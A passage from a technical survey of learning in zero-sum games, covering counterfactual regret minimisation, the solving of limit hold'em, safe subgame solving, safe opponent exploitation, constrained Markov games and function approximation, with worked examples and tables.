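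The second player should guess heads 25% of the time. Playing then earns the first player 0.50 with heads and −0.50 with tails, the same as selling, so the first player averages 0 overall. If the two selling payoffs are swapped, the second player should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the guessing part of the game is unchanged.

One approach is to treat each complete plan as a single action and solve the resulting matrix game. Kuhn poker has only 64 deterministic plans per player, but Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two betting rounds, has over $10^{86}$, according to Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*. The sequence form avoids listing every plan by describing a policy by the probability of each sequence of the player's own actions. Expected payoffs are linear in these probabilities, so a linear program can find an equilibrium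 in time polynomial in the size of the tree. However, efficient versions need memory that grows with the square of the number of information sets.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. CFR runs a separate regret-matching rule at every information set and needs memory proportional to the number of these sets. The main difficulty is deciding what payoff each rule should receive.

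Let $P_{-i}(h)$ be the probability that chance and the opponent make the choices that lead to history $h$, leaving out player $i$'s own choices. Let $u_i(h,a)$ be player $i$'s expected payoff if it takes action $a$ at $h$ and both players then follow their current policies. The counterfactual value of $a$ at information set $I$ is

$$v_i(I,a)=\sum_{h\in I}P_{-i}(h)\,u_i(h,a) .$$

It measures how much the action matters if player $i$ does everything it can to reach $I$. Zinkevich and colleagues divide by the total probability of $I$, then multiply by it when they calculate regret, which gives the same result.

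Suppose both players in Kuhn poker start with uniform policies, and the second player holds the Queen and faces a bet. Each of the two possible deals has probability 1/6, and the first player bets half the time, so each history has weight 1/12. Calling wins 2 in one and loses 2 in the other, so its counterfactual value is 0. Folding loses 1 in both, so its value is −1/6. The uniform policy earns the average, −1/12, so the regret is 1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding. Only calling has positive regret, so under regret matching the second player always calls a bet with the Queen in the next round.

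These local regrets control the regret of the whole policy. Let $R_i^T$ be player $i$'s average regret after $T$ rounds, and let $R_i^T(I)$ be the average amount by which the best fixed action at $I$ would have beaten the policy there, in counterfactual value. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that

$$R_i^T\le\sum_I\max\{R_i^T(I),0\} .$$

The gain from switching to the best policy in hindsight is the gain from changing the first decision plus the gain from changing later ones. The first part is a local regret. We can split the second part the same way at each later information set until only local regrets remain. This process never returns to the same information set because perfect recall ensures that a player's information sets form a tree.

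Regret matching keeps every local regret small. If $\Delta$ is the range of payoffs and player $i$ has $N_i$ information sets with at most $A_i$ actions each, the bound becomes

$$R_i^T\le\frac{\Delta N_i\sqrt{A_i}}{\sqrt T} .$$

The duality gap of the average policies is at most the sum of the two players' average-regret bounds, by the regret-to-equilibrium theorem. In Kuhn poker, that sum is about $68/\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds, so guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 takes about 46 million rounds.

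The average at each information set must weight each round's policy by the probability that the player's own choices in that round lead there. This solves the two-door problem from the previous section. Only the policy that always chooses correctly reaches the second door, so the weighted average always chooses correctly there. It wins half the time, as does drawing one of the two policies at random before the game.

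### Solving limit hold'em

Heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, has $3.19\times10^{14}$ information sets, far too many for the first version of CFR. Zinkevich and colleagues merged similar hands to obtain a simplified game with 57 million. They ran two billion iterations of a CFR variant that samples the cards, and reached an exploitability of 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand. For a game of that size and that many iterations, the general bound for ordinary CFR is more than a thousand times the range of payoffs, so the measured exploitability is far more informative than the bound. But the measurement covers only opponents who also treat the merged hands as identical.

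In 2015, Bowling and colleagues announced that they had essentially solved the full game. They used symmetries to reduce it to $1.38\times10^{13}$ information sets and compression to reduce the storage to about 11 terabytes. They used CFR+, which resets negative regrets to zero, so an action that did badly in the past comes back into use as soon as it does well. The program ran 1,579 iterations in 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 computers.

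The resulting policy, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game. The big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes, and a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths of it per game. Bowling and colleagues set the threshold for "essentially solved" at 1 thousandth because someone who played perfectly against Cepheus for 70 years, 12 hours a day at 200 hands an hour, could not be confident of making a profit. They also calculated that the value of the game is between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths in the dealer's favour.

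CFR's theorem covers average policies, but Cepheus is the program's final policy, so its guarantee comes from calculating a best response to it. Bowling and colleagues also computed an average but discarded it because it was more exploitable. Even for averages, the theorem needs adjusting when players take turns updating, as they do in CFR+. The two regrets then refer to different pairs of policies, so the actual payoffs no longer cancel when the regrets are added. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) describes a case where both players have zero regret and high exploitability, and repairs the proof by showing that each CFR+ update improves the player's policy.

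Exact measurements also showed how little match results reveal about worst-case play. The table gives exploitability and average losses to Cepheus for several earlier programs, in thousandths of a big blind per game:

| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |

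Hyperborean 2009 was almost twice as exploitable as Polaris 2008 but did at least as well against Cepheus. Hyperborean's designers solved a detailed model of the game in separate fragments, a method with no guarantee about exploitability.

### Regularised Nash dynamics

CFR+'s final policy did well in hold'em, but no general theorem guarantees this. Li and Huang (2026) point out in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* that the current policy of regret matching plus can fail to converge even in a matrix game with three actions per player. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) proved in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* that follow-the-regularized-leader rules can cycle in game trees just as they do in matrix games. They then studied a method, now called regularised Nash dynamics, to stop the cycling.

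The method has three steps. First, choose a reference policy $\mu$ and change the payoffs. When a player takes action $a$ at information set $I$ under policy $\pi$, it pays its opponent

$$\eta\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid I)}{\mu(a\mid I)} ,$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the change. Using an action more often than the reference does now costs something, and the game remains zero-sum. Second, let the players learn until they reach the equilibrium of the changed game. Third, make that equilibrium the new reference policy and repeat. Magnetic mirror descent with a moving magnet uses much the same idea.

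Near equilibrium in the running matrix example, each change of reference multiplies the remaining distance by about 0.64 when $\eta=1$ and by about 0.08 when $\eta=0.1$. With the smaller $\eta$, however, the players may need ten times as long to reach each fixed point.

Perolat and colleagues proved that players who use the entropy version of follow-the-regularized-leader converge to each fixed point in continuous time with exact values. They measure distance from the fixed point by the divergence between policies at each information set, weighted by how often the fixed-point policy's own choices lead there. The proof covers the payoff change above and a second version that divides a player's penalty by the probability that chance and the opponent lead to the current history. The distance shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\eta t}$ in the second version, but dividing by a small probability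 makes the penalty hard to estimate from sampled games. The version without the division is easier to use, but its guaranteed rate is $e^{-\eta\zeta t}$, where $\zeta$ is a lower bound on the probability that chance and the opponent allow play to reach each information set, and can be tiny in a large game.

The theorem about repeatedly changing the reference is narrower. It uses the version with the division, assumes that the players reach each fixed point exactly, and requires every equilibrium of the original game to be interior. It gives no convergence rate. Perolat and colleagues conjectured that the result holds without the interior condition but could not prove it. Kuhn poker violates that condition. A first player who checks with the Jack and then faces a bet must always fold in equilibrium, because calling loses 2 instead of 1. *NashDreamer* describes regularised Nash dynamics as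 provably convergent to a Nash equilibrium without mentioning these conditions, and writes the payoff change without the division. DeepNash, the Stratego program described in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), uses the method with neural networks, which the theorems don't cover.

### Other results for current policies

Other learning rules have stronger results in game trees. Li and Huang credit Lee and co-authors (2021) with a linear convergence rate for optimistic methods. They also cite Liu and co-authors (2023), whose regularised form of CFR converges linearly to the equilibrium of a penalised game and more slowly to that of the original game.

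Li and Huang studied a form of regret matching that rescales its accumulated regrets and does not require setting a step size. They proved that its current policies converge to a single equilibrium in every zero-sum matrix game, and at a linear rate near a unique equilibrium if the final step size meets a certain condition. The size of the regret vector approaches a finite limit, and near equilibrium its square grows in each round by an amount proportional to the square of the duality gap. The program can therefore monitor its progress without calculating best responses. The convergence proof does not extend to the game trees of Kuhn and Leduc poker, but in experiments on those games a similar quantity tracked the gap closely, and using it reduced the number of best-response calculations by factors of 126 and 64, respectively.

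The 2025 reduction in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* requires payoffs to be linear in each player's policy. Payoffs in a game tree aren't linear in action probabilities, but they are linear when policies are written in sequence form, so the reduction can work with the sequence form if players observe payoffs for every sequence of actions.

### Re-solving during play

No-limit hold'em, where players choose their bet sizes, has about $10^{161}$ decision points. Programs for games this large often compute a rough policy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and then solve the current part, called a subgame, in more detail during play. Solving the subgame can leave the program with a worse policy than the blueprint.

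Brown and Sandholm show how this happens in Coin Toss. They let the second player forfeit, which pays the first player 1. Under their blueprint, the first player plays three-quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails, so the chance of heads is 60% when the first player plays. Unsafe subgame solving treats this probability as fixed, so the second player always guesses heads. A first player who knows this can sell whenever the coin lands heads and play whenever it lands tails.

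The value of Coin Toss is 0, so the last column of this table is also the second player's exploitability:

| Second player's policy | Heads | Tails | Forfeit | First player's best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Maxmargin | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 0.375 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Equilibrium | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0 |

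Safe subgame solving prevents the increase by adding a choice for the opponent to the game that the program solves. After seeing its own hidden information, the opponent can either enter the subgame or take a fixed payoff. That payoff is what it could earn in the subgame by best-responding to the blueprint. In Coin Toss, it is 0 with heads and 0.50 with tails. The second player can hold the opponent to these payoffs by following the blueprint. If a new policy let the opponent earn more in any hidden situation, the opponent could enter the subgame there and take the fixed payoff everywhere else. It would then earn more on average than the blueprint allows, so the new policy couldn't be an equilibrium of the modified game.

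The simplest safe method, Resolve, guarantees only that exploitability doesn't rise, and it may return the blueprint unchanged. Maxmargin maximizes the smallest improvement over the blueprint across the opponent's hidden situations. Reach-Maxmargin also counts what the opponent gave up to enter the subgame. Under the blueprint, a first player with heads earns 0 by playing but could have earned 0.50 by selling. The second player can therefore concede up to 0.50 when the first player has heads and concentrate on tails. If several subgames follow the same decision, the second player has to split this allowance among them, because conceding all of it in each one could make entering profitable.

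*Safe* here means no more exploitable than the blueprint, a definition that *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) also uses. A safe policy can therefore still be highly exploitable if the blueprint is poor. In Brown and Sandholm's tests on simplified forms of hold'em, unsafe solving produced less exploitable policies than Resolve in eight of nine settings. In the ninth, unsafe solving raised exploitability from the blueprint's 41.4 thousandths of a big blind per hand to 396.8, while Resolve lowered it to 23.1.

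Brown and Sandholm often got better results by replacing the opponent's fixed payoffs with estimates of what the opponent would earn against the best policy for the subgames. This loses the guarantee relative to the blueprint. For Maxmargin in games without private actions, they proved that if every estimate is within $\delta$ of the true value, exploitability is at most $2\delta$ above the lowest level achievable by changing only those subgames. Their method for answering bets missing from the blueprint also uses estimates. These techniques were a key part of Libratus, the first program to beat top human players at heads-up no-limit hold'em.

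## Can a learner be safe before it has converged?

Almost every convergence theorem so far assumes that both players run the prescribed learning rule. A real opponent may use another rule, switch rules partway through, or try to mislead the learner. A player who knows the game can simply compute an equilibrium policy and play it, which secures the value of the game from the first round. The problem is harder for a player who doesn't know the game, or who wants to earn more than the value against a weak opponent.

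### What to ask of a single learner

Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso proposed two criteria in 2001. The first is rationality, which again means approaching a best response to any opponent who settles down. The second is convergence, meaning the learner's own policy settles down, usually when it plays a copy of itself. If two copies of a rational learner both settle down, each ends up best-responding to the other, so they reach an equilibrium. Fictitious play has only the first property, since it can cycle, and minimax Q-learning has only the second. Zhang's algorithm for games with states has both, assuming play reaches every state quickly.

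Neither criterion limits what the learner loses to an opponent who never settles. Powers and Shoham (2004), in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, added such a limit. They asked for three things:

- **Targeted optimality:** against a chosen class of opponents, such as those who never change their policy, the learner's average payoff approaches that of a best response.
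- **Safety:** against anyone else, its average payoff approaches at least the security level, which in a zero-sum game is the value.
- **Compatibility:** against a copy of itself, it earns close to the best payoff available.

Compatibility requires something beyond safety when players can gain by cooperating, but in a zero-sum game it follows from safety. If two copies of the learner each average at least their own value minus $\varepsilon$, neither can average more than its value plus $\varepsilon$, because the payoffs add up to zero.

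*Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (DiGiovanni and Zell, 2021) gives the formal version. For any error $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, there must be a number of rounds $T_0$ after which the average payoffs meet these benchmarks with probability at least $1-\delta$. $T_0$ may grow only polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$, the number of outcomes and the range of payoffs. The criteria don't constrain payoffs in runs shorter than $T_0$.

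Several algorithms meet some or all of the criteria by testing the opponent. AWESOME best-responds to the opponent's observed action frequencies until a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the opponent is stationary, then switches to an equilibrium it computed beforehand. CMLeS also adapts to opponents whose play depends on the last few rounds, and switches to a security policy when its rewards fall more than $\varepsilon$ below the security level. DiGiovanni and Zell note that neither algorithm has a sublinear bound on its regret relative to the equilibrium it converges to, so its losses before converging may be large.

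### Low regret is safe on average

In a repeated matrix game, any no-regret learner satisfies the safety criterion without testing anything. Let $x^*$ be an equilibrium policy for the row player. It earns at least $v$ against each $y_t$, so the best fixed policy in hindsight earns at least $Tv$ in total. The learner's total is that amount minus its regret, and therefore

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T u(x_t,y_t)\ \ge\ v-\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_T}{T} .$$

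The learner doesn't need to know $v$ or $x^*$, and the opponent can do anything, including reading the learner's policy before each move.

The payoffs in the running example lie within 1.5 of their midpoint, 0.5, so a well-tuned multiplicative-weights learner has regret of at most $3\sqrt{T\ln 2}$, or about $2.5\sqrt T$. This guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.175 over 10,000 rounds, close to the game's value of 0.2, but only −0.05 over 100 rounds and −0.59 over ten.

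An average can also hide a long run of losses. Suppose the learner uses a step size of 0.01 and the opponent plays its first column for 1,000 rounds. The learner soon plays its first row almost every time and earns about 1,930. The opponent then switches to its second column. The first row's accumulated payoff is 3,000 ahead of the second's, and this lead shrinks by only 2 per round, so the learner takes 1,500 rounds to return to an even mix and loses about 1,430 in that time. Its total over the 2,500 rounds is about 500, or 0.2 per round, which is the average the theorem guarantees. That guarantee would not have protected anyone who started relying on the learner at round 1,001.

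A learner that doesn't know the game can't avoid some early loss. *BL-WoLF*, a framework from 2003, judges a learner by the total loss caused by its ignorance, in the worst case over opponents and over a class of possible games. For example, suppose one of ten rows always pays 0, the other nine always pay −1, and the learner can't tell which is which. If it tries the rows one at a time, it loses at most 9 in total, or 4.5 on average if the order is random. Once it finds the good row, it can keep playing it and lose nothing more, so its total loss stays bounded however long the game lasts. A regret bound of order $\sqrt T$, by contrast, grows with the number of rounds $T$.

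### Why the best policy in hindsight is out of reach

In a matrix game, a learner with low regret is safe and also does nearly as well as the best fixed policy would have done against the same opponent. In a Markov game with an arbitrary opponent, only safety is feasible in general.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* for learners who can't see the opponent's actions. Their hard game works like a combination lock. At each of the $H$ steps in an episode, the learner sees one of two states, labelled 0 and 1, and picks one of two actions, also numbered 0 and 1. The opponent has a secret code of $H$ bits, which it never changes, and a secret path through the labels, which it redraws with fair coin flips in every episode. While the learner is on the path, one action keeps it there and the other takes it off. The correct action has the same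 number as the current label if the code's bit for that step is 0, and the other number if the bit is 1. A learner who leaves the path can't return to it, and only episodes that end on the path give a high reward. The opponent needs only four actions, one for each way of assigning the learner's two actions to the two next states.

A player who knew the code would stay on the path in every episode, so the best fixed policy in hindsight does very well. A learner who doesn't know the code sees a sequence of labels that look like coin tosses, both on the path and off it. It finds out only at the end whether it made a mistake, and not at which step. All it can do is try whole codes, of which there are $2^H$. With 20 steps that is about a million, and with 40 it is about a trillion. Tian and colleagues' lower bound on regret over $K$ episodes is of order

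$$\min\{\sqrt{2^H K},\,K\} ,$$

so regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes until that number is of order $2^H$.

However, the lock does not threaten the learner's security. An opponent who changed the code in every episode would limit any policy to a one-in-$2^H$ chance of success, so the value of the game is almost zero. A learner who fails every time still earns about that value, and misses only the chance to exploit an opponent who keeps the same code.

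This lock would be easy to open if the learner could see the opponent's actions. Off the path, both of the learner's actions lead to the same next state, and the opponent's action would reveal that. But an opponent with a memory can still make the problem hard by moving at random until the last step, then rewarding the learner only if its whole sequence of actions matched the code. The moves the learner sees contain no information about the code, so it is again guessing among $2^H$ sequences. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) proved a general version of this in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*. An opponent with a fixed, history-dependent policy can turn a Markov game into any problem in which a single learner acts on partial observations, and some of those problems take exponentially many episodes to learn. Even if the opponent picks at random from $H$ memoryless policies in each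 episode, the lower bound is still of order $\min\{K,2^H\}/H$.

The statistical obstacle to low regret disappears if the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode. Liu, Wang and Jin then achieve regret of order $\sqrt K$ against the best memoryless policy. But they also prove that sublinear regret remains computationally hard to achieve, even if the learner knows the game and the opponent chooses from a small, known set of memoryless policies.

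All these definitions of regret compare the learner's policies with another policy played against the same sequence of opponent policies. But an opponent who reacts to the learner would have played differently against that other policy. Policy regret accounts for those reactions and is even harder to control. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) achieves policy regret of order $\sqrt T$ by assuming that the opponent has limited memory and responds consistently. Some steps of its algorithms are computationally inefficient.

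### Competing with the value

The feasible goal is to keep the total shortfall from the value small:

$$\sum_{k=1}^K\big(v-\text{expected payoff in episode }k\big) .$$

For a learner that can't see the opponent's actions, Tian and colleagues used a form of V-learning to bound the total shortfall over $K$ episodes by order $K^{2/3}$. The bound doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has. At that rate, halving the bound on the average shortfall per episode takes eight times as many episodes.

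The value is an easy benchmark to meet against a weak opponent. In *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) proposed a stricter one, the empirical Nash value. It is the value of a modified game in which the opponent, at each state, can use only the policies it used there during play. Suppose the column player in the running example uses its first column with probability 0.5 in half the rounds and 0.6 in the other half. The best fixed policy in hindsight, always playing the first row, averages 0.65, while the value is 0.2. The empirical Nash value is 0.5, because the first row earns at least that much against both of the opponent's policies. If the opponent never changes its policy, the empirical Nash value equals what the best fixed policy would have earned. Their algorithm has a shortfall of order $\sqrt K$ in that case, and the bound rises to $K^{2/3}$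 as the opponent varies its policy more.

The slower rate comes from out-of-date value estimates. Suppose the learner's loss at a state late in the game is 0 in the first 990,000 of a million episodes and 1 in each of the last 10,000. The running average of that loss is only 0.01 by the end. The learner's rule for earlier states uses this average, so it counts a total loss of at most 100 when the true total is 10,000. Forgetting old data faster would help here, but it would make the estimates noisier in games where the opponent doesn't change.

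Later the same year, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, achieved a shortfall of order

$$H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$$

against any opponent, measured from the empirical Nash value and ignoring logarithms. Their learner keeps a large collection of candidate tables, each with a prediction for every state, and learns which ones to trust from the total loss of each episode. This settles what is possible with unlimited computing power, but not what is practical. With ten states, ten steps and 1,000 episodes, the limit on the number of candidates is about $10^{40}$. The paper's introduction also describes low regret against the best fixed policy as well established when the opponent's actions are visible. Liu, Wang and Jin's lower bound rules that out in general, and the earlier bound for visible actions that Tian and colleagues discuss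 uses the game's value as its benchmark.

Even this bound gives no protection at first. With 10 steps per episode, 100 states in all, 10 actions and payoffs between 0 and 1 per step, it limits the average shortfall after $K$ episodes to about $10{,}000/\sqrt K$ per episode. This limit stays above 10, the largest total payoff possible in an episode, until the learner has played a million episodes, and it takes ten billion episodes to fall to 0.1.

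### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A player who knows the game but not the opponent can do much better. It can start from an equilibrium policy, watch for mistakes, and deviate when there is something to gain. According to Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Ganzfried and Sandholm showed that a player can sometimes exploit an opponent and stay safe, disproving their own earlier conjecture that this was impossible. The two goals seem to conflict in the running example. The equilibrium policy misses most of what the player could win from an opponent who always plays the first column, but every other policy has a worst case below the value of 0.2.

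The solution in Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012), *Safe opponent exploitation*, depends on gifts. An opponent gives a gift when it plays something that isn't a best response to one of the learner's equilibrium policies. The learner then earns more than the value without having taken any risk, and can afford to risk the surplus later. Let $k_t$ be the surplus before round $t$, starting at zero. The learner may use any policy whose exploitability is at most $k_t$. After seeing the opponent's action $b_t$, it updates

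$$k_{t+1}=k_t+u(x_t,b_t)-v .$$

The policy $x_t$ earns at least $v-k_t$ against any opponent strategy, so the surplus $k_t$ can't become negative. Since $k_{T+1}$ is the learner's total expected payoff over the first $T$ rounds minus $Tv$, that total is at least $Tv$ for every $T$.

The running example contains no gifts, because both columns are best responses to the only equilibrium policy. Suppose, then, that the column player also has a third action, which pays the row player 1 whichever row it chooses. Using it is a mistake, and the value is still 0.2. Suppose also that the learner suspects the opponent of overusing the first column, so it plays its first row as often as the surplus allows:

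| Round | Probability of first row | Opponent's column | Expected payoff | Surplus afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | Third | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | First | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 | Second | −1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | Second | −0.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.4 | First | 0.2 | 0 |

The opponent played better than the learner had predicted and won back everything it had given away. The learner still earned 1.0 over five rounds, an average of 0.2 per round, which is the value of the game. If the opponent had kept playing the first column, the learner would have earned 2 per round from round 3 onwards.

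The surplus must exclude the learner's luck in drawing its own action. Suppose the learner plays its equilibrium policy, draws the first row and wins 2 against the first column. If it counts the extra 1.8 as a gift, it may play the first row with certainty in the next round, and an opponent who expects this wins 1. If it draws the second row instead, it returns to equilibrium play, and nothing offsets the bad draw. Its expected total over the two rounds is −0.08, compared with 0.4 for equilibrium play. The update above avoids this by using the policy's expected payoff against the opponent's action, regardless of which row was drawn.

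In poker the learner also has to know which cards the opponent held. An algorithm that Jeary and Turrini adapt from Ganzfried and Sandholm uses the cards shown at the end of each hand. It assumes that the opponent would have done the learner as much damage as possible in every situation that didn't arise, so it never overestimates a gift.

An earlier method by McCracken and Bowling adds a small allowance to the surplus in every round, whether or not the opponent has made a mistake. The allowance shrinks over time, so the average loss it permits tends to zero. An allowance of $1/t$ in round $t$ adds up to about 9.8 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.001 per round, but it adds up to 2.9 over the first ten rounds, or 0.29 per round. Like a no-regret learner, the method is safe in the long run but can lose substantially at the start.

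In large games, exact equilibria and the exact value $v$ are unknown, so Jeary and Turrini replace $v$ with the worst-case payoff of the program's starting policy. The same accounting then works, but it guarantees a lower payoff. In the original running example, a learner that starts from the uniform policy is guaranteed only 0. When the opponent plays the first column, the uniform policy earns 0.5, and all of it counts as surplus the learner can risk, even though the first column is not a mistake against an equilibrium policy.

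Some 2026 work limits the risk of each policy separately instead of keeping a running account. In *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026), every policy the agent uses, including those meant only to gather information, must have a worst case within a fixed amount $\rho$ of the starting policy's. In the running example with $\rho=0.1$, the learner can play its first row with any probability between about 0.37 and 0.45. At the upper end it earns 0.35 per round against an opponent who always plays the first column, instead of 0.2. But a cleverer opponent can take 0.1 per round from it for as long as the game lasts, whereas Ganzfried and Sandholm's learner never falls behind. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) uses the opponent's observed frequencies to propose a deviation, then computes an exact best response to that deviation to measure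 its worst case before playing it. This works only in games small enough to solve.

Matching pennies shows how severe the trade-off can be when the opponent has made no mistakes to draw on. Suppose the learner believes that the opponent always plays heads, and chooses its probabilities so that it earns $\lambda$ if this is true. It then falls $1-\lambda$ short of the payoff it could have had. If the opponent instead always plays tails, the learner earns $-\lambda$ when it could have earned 1, a shortfall of $1+\lambda$. The two shortfalls always add up to 2, and *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves that no policy can improve on this. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* instead uses statistics to build a set of policies that contains the opponent's true policy with high probability, and keeps the expected payoff above the security level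 with high probability. Because the set is inferred from past rounds, it gives little protection if the opponent changes its policy in the next one.

### Limits on harm while learning

The only harm considered so far is a low payoff. A constrained Markov game adds a separate cost, such as 1 for each collision, and a limit $d$ on the expected total cost per episode. The learner must maximize its payoff while keeping its expected cost within $d$, and the opponent's actions may affect both the payoff and the cost.

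The standard approach gives the cost a price. The learner maximises its payoff minus $\lambda_k$ times its cost, and after each episode it adjusts the price according to the cost $c_k$ it incurred:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(c_k-d)\} .$$

The price therefore rises by at least $\eta(c_k-d)$ in every episode. If it starts at zero, adding up the changes over $K$ episodes gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^K (c_k-d)\ \le\ \frac{\lambda_{K+1}}{\eta} .$$

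If the Lagrange multiplier never exceeds some number $M$ and the step size is $1/\sqrt K$, the total overrun is at most $M\sqrt K$. Proofs of this kind usually bound the multiplier by assuming that some policy stays within the limit by a fixed margin. In a game, that policy must keep the margin against every opponent strategy, since otherwise the opponent can force violations on any learner.

Such a bound means that the average overrun per episode tends to zero, which is much weaker than never exceeding the limit. Suppose the limit is one collision per 1,000 episodes, $M$ is 10 and training lasts a million episodes. The limit itself allows 1,000 collisions, the bound allows 10,000 more, and all of them may come early in training. The sum also lets episodes below the limit offset those above it, so a learner that alternates between no collisions and twice the limit has no overrun by this measure.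 Such swings can occur because training is itself a zero-sum game: the learner is updated to raise the penalized payoff, and the Lagrange multiplier is updated to lower it. With plain gradient steps they can cycle, for the same reason that two players do, so the final policy may violate the limit even if the average over training doesn't.

To satisfy the limit in every episode, the learner needs some knowledge in advance, because otherwise it can only find out whether an action is safe by trying it. If it already knows a safe policy, it can explore a little. Suppose a baseline policy crashes in at most 1% of episodes against any opponent, the limit is 5%, and an untested policy might crash every time. If the learner tests new policies in a randomly chosen fraction $\rho$ of episodes and uses the baseline in the rest, its crash probability is at most $\rho+0.01(1-\rho)$. This is within the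 limit if $\rho$ is at most about 4%, or one episode in 25. If the limit is zero, the learner can't test anything that might crash. Safety filters for robots, which override dangerous actions, depend on the same kind of advance knowledge.

An opponent makes such tests harder to trust. In a one-player problem, 10,000 trials of a policy without a crash are good evidence that its crash rate is below about 0.03%. In a game, they are evidence only about the crash rate against an opponent who behaves as the opponent did in those trials. A car that merges aggressively may never collide with drivers who always brake, but it may hit a driver who doesn't.

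## What can be proved when the game is too large for a table?

The bounds for games with states grow with the number of states, so they guarantee nothing useful in a game like Go, where a program never sees most positions. Such a program has to apply what it learned in some positions to others, so it computes values from a function with adjustable parameters. Convergence proofs need assumptions about which functions the parameters can produce. With the right assumptions, a learner may need only a moderate number of games even if there are infinitely many states. But some of the methods that achieve this rely on computations that nobody knows how to carry out for a neural network.

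### What replaces the number of states

A function class $\mathcal F$ is the set of all functions that the parameters can produce. Each function $f$ in it gives an estimate $f(s,a,b)$ of the row player's total payoff from state $s$ onwards, starting with actions $a$ and $b$. In *The Power of Exploiter*, Jin, Liu and Yu (2021) proved a guarantee for zero-sum Markov games that allows very general classes, including non-linear ones. The guarantee rests on three assumptions.

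Realisability means that the class contains the true values. In a game, these include the equilibrium values and also the values of every policy the learner might derive from $\mathcal F$, when the opponent best-responds to it. To see how this can fail, suppose a program estimates the payoffs of the running example as a score for the row plus a score for the column. With equal amounts of data from all four cells, the least-squares fit is:

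| | Column plays first action | Column plays second action |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays first action | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Row plays second action | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The first row now looks better by 0.5 whatever the column player does, so the program always plays it. That policy has exploitability 1.2, the worst possible in this game. More data won't help, because no function of this form comes close to the true payoffs.

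The Bellman update from Shapley's method replaces each estimate $f(s,a,b)$ with the payoff plus the expected value of the next state's estimated matrix game (times $\gamma$ in a discounted game). The class is complete if updating any of its functions gives a function that is also in the class. Jin, Liu and Yu allow the updated functions to lie in a second, larger class $\mathcal G$. They also require the updated functions to lie in $\mathcal G$ when the update uses a fixed policy for the row player and a best response for the opponent.

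A class can contain the true values and still not be complete. Take a discounted game with two states, $\gamma=0.9$ and no payoffs, where both states always lead to the second. Suppose the program estimates the first state's value as $w$ and the second's as $2w$. Setting $w=0$ gives the right values. For any other $w$, the update gives $1.8w$ in both states, which the program can't represent, so it uses the closest fit, $w'=1.08w$. Each update therefore makes the error 8% larger, even with unlimited data. Jin, Liu and Yu also cite exponential lower bounds for one-player problems whose optimal values are exactly linear, so realisability alone isn't enough for an efficient method.

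Every function added to $\mathcal F$ brings new policies and new updates, and the assumptions have to hold for those too, so a very large class is not necessarily the safest choice.

The third assumption limits complexity. Suppose a player has a million actions, exactly one of which gives a reward of 1, and the class contains one function for each action that could be the rewarding one. The class is realisable and complete, and the logarithm of its size is only about 14. But each failed action rules out only one function, so the player may have to try almost every action. The Bellman–Eluder dimension measures this difficulty. A function's Bellman error is the difference between the function and its update. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of situations such that, for each situation, some function has a large Bellman error there but small errors in all the earlier ones.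 In the example, the dimension is about a million.

For a table, the dimension is at most the number of combinations of state and actions, up to a logarithmic factor. For functions that are linear in $d$ features and satisfy completeness, it is about $d$. A variant of this dimension is also small when the game is shown through camera images of a few underlying states, even if the program doesn't know which state each image shows.

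### Linear games

The strongest guarantee that comes with a practical algorithm is for games with linear structure. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium*, assume that a known function $\phi$ describes each combination of state and actions by $d$ numbers, and that

$$r(s,a,b)=\phi(s,a,b)^\top\theta,\qquad P(s'\mid s,a,b)=\phi(s,a,b)^\top\mu(s') ,$$

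with $\theta$ and $\mu$ unknown. If the features are non-negative and add up to one, they act as the weights of a mixture of $d$ fixed distributions over next states. The values of all policies are then linear in the features, and the class is complete.

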